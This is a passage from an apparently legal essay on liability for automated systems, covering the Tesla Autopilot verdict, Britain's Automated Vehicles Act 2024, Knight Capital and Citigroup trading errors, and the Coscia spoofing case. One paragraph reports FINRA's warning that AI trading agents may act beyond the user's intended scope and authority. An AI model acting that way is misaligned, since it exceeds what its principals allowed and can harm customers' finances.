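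This seems to be the best evidence against Tesla, because the company had data showing that this customer was repeatedly misusing Autopilot. Tesla could also have fixed the problem cheaply by making the lockout last longer.

The plaintiffs also had a good argument that Autopilot should not have been available on the road McGee was driving on. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road with a stop sign at the end. In 2017, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not replied. The plaintiffs' experts said General Motors already restricted Super Cruise this way, a practice known as geofencing.

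### Marketing

In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed during filming. That year, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before McGee's crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

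There is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard any of these statements, and he did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car. Judge Bloom held that this did not affect whether the danger was obvious, because the test is what a reasonable person would have known. The marketing could therefore help the plaintiffs even if McGee never saw or heard it.

It is harder to see how marketing McGee never saw could have caused the crash. The plaintiffs had a stronger argument about the name "Autopilot", which he obviously knew and which NHTSA had called misleading. He also said he had probably watched videos about the car online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

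The evidence that the name Autopilot confused people in general was mixed. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Even 7 per cent of a large fleet is a lot of people. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the court criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

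To hold Tesla liable, the jury had to find that a defective design or an inadequate warning helped to cause the crash, so the verdict does not make companies liable for exaggeration alone. Tesla's marketing made those findings easier, because it is harder to blame customers for trusting a product too much when its maker has encouraged them to.

### Tesla's case that the driver alone was to blame

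In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". McGee was speeding in the dark with his eyes off the road and his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that "no other car in existence would have stopped". He had admitted knowing that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that the car would not stop for them.

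Tesla added that people dropped phones long before Autopilot existed, and that drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' two experts, had conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have been using his phone in an ordinary car.

That concession hurt the plaintiffs' case but did not end it. They had to prove only that a defect was probably a substantial factor, not that McGee would have left his phone alone. A driver who has to steer has an obvious reason not to search the floor for long. Judge Bloom also pointed out that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and that a defect does not have to be the main one.

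The plaintiffs' argument about braking was much weaker than the other two. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and Tesla said tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed none could have avoided the crash at his speed. But a longer lockout would have kept Autopilot off for the rest of his trip, and geofencing would have kept it off on that road.

Tesla objected that no comparable car in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted. But one missing feature would be enough if it made the car defective and helped cause the crash.

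### How the jury's percentages produce $42.57 million

The jury deliberated for about seven hours. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, then divided the fault between McGee and Tesla.

| | Benavides Leon | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59.00 million | $70.00 million | $129.00 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.53 million | $46.90 million | $86.43 million |
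| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.47 million | $23.10 million | $42.57 million |

Tesla owes only its own share, because Florida generally does not let a claimant in a negligence or product liability case collect the whole sum from one wrongdoer. McGee was not a defendant at the trial. He had settled with the plaintiffs earlier for an undisclosed amount, so he does not have to pay the $86.43 million, which measures his share of the blame.

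Tesla also says the jury overvalued the losses. The jury put Angulo's at $70 million, more than the $54 million his side had asked for. If the verdict on liability stands, Tesla wants the court to cut the total to $69 million, which would reduce Tesla's share to about $23 million.

### Why the jury did not divide the punitive damages

The $200 million in punitive damages brings Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Compensatory damages repay a loss and can be split between two parties who caused it, while punitive damages punish one party for its own behaviour. The jury could award punitive damages only if it found, by "clear and convincing evidence", that Tesla itself was guilty of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew of the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had.

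The jury therefore based the $200 million on Tesla's conduct alone. Reducing it by 67 per cent would have deducted McGee's share of the fault from an amount that never included it.

The percentages may still limit the punitive damages, because Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters say she should have applied it to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would allow up to $127.71 million.

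They have a good precedent in *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023). The jury in that case awarded $300,000 in compensation and found the defendant half responsible, and the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the defendant's $150,000 share. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds a hypothetical case in which a defendant is 1 per cent to blame for a $1 million loss. The defendant would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under Judge Bloom's method it could face $3 million in punitive damages. This may be the easiest argument for Tesla to win on appeal, since a court could accept it without overturning the finding that Tesla was liable.

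### The judge's refusal and the appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Insurance Journal, she said that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. No decision had become public by early December 2026.

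On liability, Tesla's supporters rely heavily on a Florida statute that requires juries to judge a design by what was technically possible when the product was made. The Chamber also argues that the plaintiffs' theory gives carmakers an incentive to leave out driver assistance, even though such features may save lives. The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing and better driver monitoring, but not that every car does, so Tesla could have reduced its liability by selling a car without driver assistance.

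The plaintiffs can reply that a new feature often brings a new danger. A power saw needs a guard that a handsaw doesn't, and nobody thinks requiring one penalises the makers of power saws. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made drivers less attentive, so Tesla had to address that effect. They can also cite Super Cruise as evidence that geofencing was technically possible.

Tesla's lawyers want a new trial in any event. They say the plaintiffs distracted the jury with Musk's predictions, other crashes that were not similar enough, and a claim that Tesla had covered up crash data, although the judge had found no bad faith. They also argue that the whole verdict must be thrown out if any one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence. That could matter a good deal, because the theory about braking was weak.

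The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida's Supreme Court has required wrongdoing "equivalent to manslaughter" before a jury can award punitive damages against a manufacturer. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another Autopilot crash, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers. Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned what the plaintiff could plead. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla, responds that the plaintiff in *Banner* had already finished gathering evidence.

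The plaintiffs' best response is probably McGee's 23 strikeouts. A general warning to all drivers carries less weight when the company has records of one driver repeatedly ignoring it. It is much more doubtful that this amounts to something like manslaughter.

Tesla's supporters also argue that the federal Constitution limits punitive damages to roughly the amount of compensation when the compensation is already large. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $85 million in all. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

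### What the verdict means for drivers

The verdict did little to help McGee. The jury assigned him twice as much fault as Tesla, and he could have faced a judgment of tens of millions of dollars if he had not settled. His belief that the car would stop did not excuse him, just as faith in cruise control had not excused Packin in 1969. But that belief helped the victims' case against Tesla, because it was evidence that the product had misled its user.

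A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that the driver misused its system and bears most of the blame. If the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse, and its design or warnings made it more likely, it may have to pay for part of the harm. The driver still has a duty to supervise the system, and victims can sue the manufacturer as well as the driver.

The plaintiffs' case was probably stronger because the victims were bystanders. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Jurors may be less willing to make a manufacturer pay when the person who misused the car is the one suing. Other courts do not have to follow a jury's verdict, though a ruling from the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight.

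Plaintiffs are already making similar claims elsewhere. The Next Web (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit against Tesla and the driver of a Tesla that drove into a house. The claims against Tesla are design defect and failure to warn, and the claim against the driver is negligence. In Florida, a state senator introduced a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and to restrict punitive damages against them. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but he can reintroduce it.

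## The British law that releases the person in the driving seat

McGee was still the driver while Autopilot steered his Tesla, as Packin was while cruise control held his speed. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a different rule for cars that can drive without supervision. The person in the driving seat will not commit an offence because of how such a car drives itself. Instead, a company that took responsibility for the car in advance will answer to a regulator. Parliament passed the Act after a four-year review by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, but the Act's main provisions were not yet in force in summer 2026.

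### Which cars qualify

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car only if it passes the "self-driving test". The car must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels "autonomously" when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system fails this test because it needs a driver who watches the road, so McGee and Aziz Riad would have had no immunity in Britain either.

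The car must drive to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The minister judges this using a statement of safety principles, whose aim must be for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Each authorisation lists the places and conditions in which a feature may drive, and how the person switches it on and off. It also classifies the feature as either "user-in-charge", meaning somebody in the car must be able to take over, or "no-user-in-charge", meaning a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey instead.

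### What the user is excused from

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines the user-in-charge as a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature is on. That person has immunity from any offence arising from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving.

The Act removes the user's liability for what the car does, but still treats the user as the driver for the purposes of all other legislation. So even for these cars, Parliament did not accept Packin's argument that he was not "driving" because a machine was.

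The user therefore keeps many of a driver's duties. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the user must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed and within the alcohol and drug limits. Users do not have to watch the road and may watch the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when they need to take over. They may not use a mobile phone.

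The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking if the user chooses to leave the car there, or users who tamper with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorised. It is also an offence to switch the feature on when a competent and careful user would see that the car is in a dangerous state. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

A user who climbs into the back to sleep, much as Wang moved to the passenger seat in China, stops being the user-in-charge and loses the immunity. Using a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it will itself be an offence, unless the car has an authorised no-user-in-charge feature and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey.

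### One journey, before and after a transition demand

A transition demand is the car's request that the user take control within a set time, called the transition period. The Act does not specify how long this period must be. The department describes 10 seconds, the minimum in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, as an international benchmark.

Suppose a woman is going home by motorway in an authorised car with a 10-second transition period.

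| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 17:30:00 | She drives to the motorway | She does |
| 17:42:00 | She switches on the feature and starts a film on the car's screen | The company responsible for the car |
| 18:05:00 | It starts to rain heavily, and the car issues a transition demand | Still the company |
| 18:05:06 | She takes the wheel | She does, for her own driving |
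| 18:05:10 | If she has not taken the wheel, the period ends and the car alerts her again | She does, unless the car handles her failure to respond unsafely |

If the car speeds through roadworks at 17:50, nobody can prosecute her for it. The same is true if it drifts into another lane at 18:05:04, because the car has to keep driving safely throughout the transition period.

She may take the wheel when the car is already so close to a lorry that no careful driver could avoid hitting it at 18:05:07. She keeps her immunity in that case, because the crash results from something the car did earlier, but she loses it if her own careless steering also contributed.

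If the person in the driving seat sleeps through the car's demand to take over, the car has to deal with that safely, for example by bringing itself to a controlled stop. She could then be prosecuted for an offence that results from what the car does after the time for taking over ends, such as stopping somewhere illegal. But if the car stops dead in a fast lane because it doesn't meet the safety requirements for handling a missed demand, she keeps her immunity.

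She would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she argues instead that the car mishandled her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. Courts will probably decide most such cases on the car's records of when it issued the demand and when the user took the wheel.

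### The company that answers instead

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or individual with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. The government must name it in a public register, and an authorisation takes effect only when it appears there.

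If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can order the company to prevent a repeat or to compensate road users. It can also fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

The company does not take over the driver's criminal liability. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) describes an immunity for the driver and "civil sanctions" for the company. If the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, the driver is immune, and the company is not guilty of causing death by dangerous driving. Prosecutors could still consider a corporate manslaughter charge, but they would have to prove a gross failure in how the company was run.

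The new crimes for these companies mostly concern information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it has to provide, unless it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. An individual can be sentenced to up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident whose risk the missing information would have revealed. If the regulations require it, the company must also nominate a person to be responsible for the information. That person can be guilty along with the company, as can a senior manager who consented to the offence.

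These offences would apply to a company that hid a known fault, but not to one that underestimated its danger through honest carelessness. The French court convicted Airbus partly for underestimating the danger of its speed probes, so the British Act is considerably more lenient towards manufacturers on this point.

### Who pays the victim

The user's immunity does not help an injured pedestrian, but she can claim under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim first. She does not need to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driving seat can also claim, which ordinary compulsory motor insurance does not allow.

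The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as another driver or the car's manufacturer. If the pedestrian's losses are £100,000, the insurer pays her that amount and then sues the manufacturer, but it has to prove a defect. If it can't prove one, the insurer bears the loss and the pedestrian keeps her money. A court can still reduce her compensation if she was partly to blame.

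This solves much of the problem of expensive AI claims, because an insurer can afford experts and litigation, but it doesn't solve the problem of access to evidence. Insurers need to know whether the car was driving itself, since a victim hit while the person was driving still has to prove negligence. The Department for Transport is considering requiring companies to keep the relevant data for 39 months, which would cover the three years in which an injured person can normally sue, plus three months to retrieve the data.

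In Germany, the victim usually does not need to know who or what was driving. Under the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injury or damage caused by its operation, and the main exception is force majeure. Switching on an automated feature does not change this. When the German parliament adapted the law to automated driving, it doubled the cap on the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries caused by such a feature, from €5 million to €10 million per accident. The keeper's compulsory insurer normally pays and can pursue the manufacturer. A German driver can also be liable, unless he proves that he was not at fault. Neither country makes the victim sue a carmaker, but the German rule has the advantage of covering cars with and without automation in the same way.

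### What is in force

The official revised text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to 11 June 2026, marked the whole authorisation scheme as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised car, so nobody can claim the immunity. The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but until the new scheme starts, it applies only to cars the government has listed as able to drive themselves.

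Some smaller parts of the 2024 Act are in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the permit scheme for automated taxis and buses took effect on 15 May.

From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving", "driverless" or able to "drive itself" unless the government has listed or authorised it. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists all the protected terms. "Autopilot" is not one of them, but the Act also has a broader offence of misleading people into thinking an unauthorised car can safely drive itself.

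The government plans to implement the whole Act by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*. Two consultations cover much of what is missing. In the first, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the government asked whether the law should set a minimum transition period, whether users need special training, and what they should be allowed to do while the car drives itself. It had not published its response by 28 July 2026.

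The second, *Automated vehicles* (2026), opened in June and proposed ten safety principles. It would hold self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver, which the government considers higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought this too low for a machine. The government replied that a higher standard would be hard to define and would delay cars that could save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because too few self-driving cars will be on British roads to produce reliable figures. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final principles before the minister can authorise any car.

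### Liability moves only to a company that has accepted it

The Act's best feature is that it gives users immunity only in cars for which a named company is already responsible. In the earlier cases, courts had to decide after the harm whether anyone besides the driver should be held responsible, and the prosecutors in Tempe and Gardena charged only the drivers. Under the British scheme, the regulator knows which company to pursue from the day a car is authorised, and has checked that it can pay. The regulator can also act after a minor infraction, before anyone is hurt.

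But a company can avoid this responsibility by not applying to have its car authorised as self-driving. If it sells the car as driver assistance, the customer remains liable for the driving even if the car handles nearly every journey without help. This could encourage manufacturers to stay at Level 2, where the evidence that people supervise badly is strongest. The marketing rules make that choice less attractive, because the manufacturer then can't tell customers that the car drives itself. But those rules don't help a driver who comes to trust the car too much through experience.

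### The objection about short takeover periods

The transition demand could make the user take the blame for the machine again. The woman in the example had been watching a film for over 20 minutes, as the law allowed, and would have 10 seconds to work out what was happening around her. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 300 metres in that time. The Flight 447 pilots, who were trained professionals, were in a similar position when the autopilot disconnected.

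The law addresses this by making the government set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must also cope safely if they never respond. The user does not have to notice danger unprompted, as Vasquez had to, and the car should keep driving while she gets ready, whereas the Air France pilots had to take over at once.

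That works well for someone who does nothing, because the car must then avoid a crash by itself. It works less well for someone who grabs the wheel after four seconds, still confused, and steers into another car. Once she takes the wheel, she is the driver, and she can lose her immunity if she falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". She might have been legally safer if she had ignored the demand. A court could read that phrase generously and allow for her having only just looked up, but the Act does not require it to. The draft safety principles don't address the handover either, and the government has left it to regulations it has yet to write.

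## Knight Capital and the duty to control a trading system

Britain plans to make companies answer to a regulator for how their cars drive. American brokers have had a similar responsibility for their trading software since 2011, when a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule began requiring reasonable controls on the orders they send to exchanges. The first firm the SEC penalised under the rule was Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a botched software update.

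### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out to be filled. The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the history of the fault. Knight accepted the SEC order without admitting or denying its findings.

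The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was filled. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the move.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which began on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so the flag would start only the new function. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

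Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

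Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

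### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that give their customers direct access. The table compares the main requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011) with what the SEC found at Knight.

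| Part of the rule | What a broker must have | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and a written description of the controls | No adequate procedures for releasing new code or responding to a malfunction; an incomplete and partly inaccurate description |
| (c)(1)(i) | Controls that reject orders once they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit | No automatic block when the whole firm's exposure grew too large |
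| (c)(1)(ii) | Controls that reject erroneous orders, including duplicates | No check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| (e)(1) | A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered whether the router might malfunction |
| (e)(2) | A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply with the rule | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

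The most serious gap was in the capital limits. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened. The program they were watching gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so they had to know each one from memory. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

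The charges did not rely on two other parts of the rule. Under (c)(2), a broker must block orders that would break other securities rules and restrict who can use its trading systems. Under (d), it must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the (c)(2) checks, but it stays responsible if those checks fail. This is much like a non-delegable duty, except that the broker owes it to the regulator, not to an injured person.

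### A violation without intent or harm

Knight's violation was having market access without reasonable controls. The SEC dated it from 14 July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the accident, and could have brought much the same case if the router had never gone wrong. It did not have to prove that anyone at Knight intended the 4 million trades or could have foreseen them, or that the missing controls caused the loss.

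The rule is closer to negligence without the need to prove injury or causation. It is not quite strict liability, because a broker with sensible controls can have an accident without breaking it. A broker therefore gains little by arguing that its software acted by itself. Packin and Baker could at least say that their cruise controls had malfunctioned, but Knight had a duty to have safeguards in place in case its router malfunctioned.

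The order states that Knight "willfully" violated the rule. In securities law, according to a footnote, the word means only that "the person charged with the duty knows what he is doing", so Knight did not need to know it was breaking a rule. Fraud, by contrast, requires a guilty state of mind. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace that requirement if an AI agent commits a financial crime with no person behind it.

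This approach is vulnerable to hindsight. After an accident, any check that would have prevented it looks like one that a reasonable firm would have had, and the SEC did cite the events of 1 August as evidence that Knight's controls were inadequate. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. This test is fairer because a firm can apply it before anything goes wrong. Knight had not applied it to its router, which carried roughly 1 per cent of all US share trading.

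### Whether the penalty or the loss deterred more

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of the $460 million it had lost on the trades in one morning. The loss almost certainly deterred other brokers more than the penalty did. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives.

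But firms don't always learn the right lesson from a loss. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise, then mistakenly kept using it to quote real prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders to the market, and ten months later one of them did.

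A firm also can't lose more than it has, so the prospect of a loss gives a broker no reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for. The accident left Knight short of the capital that regulators require, and a larger error might have left it unable to pay the firms it had traded with. A regulator can in theory address this by penalising weak controls before an accident, though Knight's penalty came 14 months after its accident.

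The order was probably more useful to other brokers as a list of what to fix. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule and advises brokers to check their own systems for the failings found at Knight.

### The objection that the rule punishes paperwork

Some of the findings look like complaints about documents. The best example is the chief executive's certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have stated that the controls did comply. Better wording would not have stopped any of the orders, and the SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the certificate was correct.

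The paperwork objection doesn't apply to the rest of the case. An automatic block at a capital limit, or a check that the router was sending out no more than it took in, would probably have cut the episode short, whatever Knight had written down. Even the missing written procedures had a practical purpose. The SEC concluded that a procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the new code, which would have taken a second technician very little time, could have revealed the missed server and prevented the whole event. The SEC thought that a procedure for monitoring the error emails could have prevented it too.

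Knight's compliance department had already assessed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, and eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's certificate. But in that assessment, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The written description of the controls was so incomplete that reviewers had to correct it before they could judge whether the controls were adequate. Knight did not add one trading desk to the description until July 2012, after the desk had been making erroneous trades for months.

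### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

In a more recent British case, a person made the first mistake. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one per unit, and the box the trader checked showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

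A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the "soft" ones with one click. "Hard" blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader clicked OK on a final box showing the remaining $196 billion, and nearly all of it went to an algorithm that was meant to sell the shares over the day. Other controls suspended most of the orders, but the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. By then a leading European share index had fallen by about 4 per cent, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

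In May 2024 the FCA fined the company £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) calls the trader's mistake the "immediate cause", but both regulators based their cases on the company's controls. The company's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, but London had none, and the FCA found that one would have stopped the entire sale. The staff covering for the usual monitoring team that morning did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The PRA had repeatedly told the company since 2018 that its trading controls were poor.

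The FCA treated the ease of dismissing 711 warnings as a fault in the pop-up, although the trader could easily have taken all the blame and become another of Elish's moral crumple zones. As in Knight's case, nobody had to prove intent, and the FCA found that the company had committed the breaches "negligently or inadvertently".

The FCA also based its fine on the missing control rather than the size of the accident. It started from the £480.8 million that the desks using the order system had earned since May 2013, when New York got its block. It took 15 per cent of that to reflect the seriousness of the breach, which gave £72.1 million. It then cut this figure by 45 per cent, mainly because the company had made repairs and cooperated and because the PRA was also going to fine it, and took 30 per cent off the remainder for settling early. It could have raised the fine for deterrence but thought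 it high enough. The two fines came to £61.6 million, or roughly $78 million at the time, so Citigroup, unlike Knight, paid more in penalties than it lost on the trades.

### AI agents that trade

American regulators have so far taken the same approach to AI. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, says in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The report warns that AI agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and suggests that firms track what agents do and consider where a human should oversee them. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. Firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy",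 he said, though the SEC will not tell them which models to use.

FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, was more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggested that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs, decide who has authority to shut an agent down, and keep agents out of trading and payment systems. The advice about shutdowns could have helped Knight. The suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems goes further than the Market Access Rule, which lets any software trade if the broker's controls are adequate.

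Some brokers already let customers connect their accounts to other companies' AI agents, which can then place trades. Members of Congress including Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to Atkins that, in their disclosures, the brokers deny controlling, supervising or monitoring these agents. The members asked whether a customer's choice to use an agent relieves the broker of any of its duties.

The Market Access Rule requires a broker that gives an AI agent access to an exchange to have controls on the agent's orders, whoever built the agent. A disclaimer to the customer therefore shouldn't release the broker from its obligations to the SEC. But those controls mostly catch orders that are too large, badly priced or duplicated. If an agent misread its instructions and put a retired customer's savings into one risky share, in orders of ordinary size, those orders could pass every control.

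## Whose intent and knowledge count when a program trades

Knight broke the Market Access Rule without meaning to make any of its 4 million trades. Other trading rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. A program's state of mind can't satisfy those rules, so a court has to look for the intent or knowledge in a person. In an American case, the design of a trader's program helped convict him of a crime. In a Singapore case, a company kept its claim to a huge windfall because the man who wrote its program had not known about the mistake behind the windfall.

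### How spoofing works

Spoofing is placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone trades on it. The aim is to make other traders think that supply or demand has changed. The US Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, explained spoofing with an example about corn futures. These are contracts to buy or sell corn at a set price on a later date. The table follows that example and assumes each small order is for five contracts of 5,000 bushels each.

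| Step | What the trader does | Price per bushel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places a small order to buy at $3.00 | $3.05 |
| 2 | Places large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on down | Falls to $3.00 |
| 3 | Buys through the small order and cancels the large ones | $3.00 |
| 4 | Places a small order to sell at $3.10, and large orders to buy at $3.01, $3.02 and so on up | Rises to $3.10 |
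| 5 | Sells through the small order and cancels the large ones | $3.10 |

The trader gains 10 cents on each of 25,000 bushels, or $2,500. The trader places the large orders only to move the price, and has to cancel them quickly. If somebody accepted them, the trader would have to sell a lot of corn at a low price or buy it at a high price.

Cancelling an order is legal and common. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders, according to the defendant in the Chicago case. In spoofing, the trader intends to cancel the order when placing it, and a list of cancelled orders does not prove that intent by itself.

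### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Coscia used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one cycle, he sold five copper contracts, then bought five at a price lower by the smallest step the market allowed. Large buy orders pushed the price up before the sale, and large sell orders pushed it down before the purchase. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

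Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. He also described three events that would make them cancel the large orders:

- a set time passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- another trader filled part of a large order;
- the small order filled completely.

The second of these conditions looks the most damaging, because a trader who wants to sell 50 contracts has no obvious reason to withdraw the offer when a buyer has just taken the first few. A time limit can be a sensible precaution, since prices move. Coscia's small orders had no condition that cancelled them after a partial fill. When government lawyers asked him about the difference before the trial, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said the condition reduced his risk, but the risk it reduced was that somebody would accept his order, and traders normally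 place orders so that somebody will accept them.

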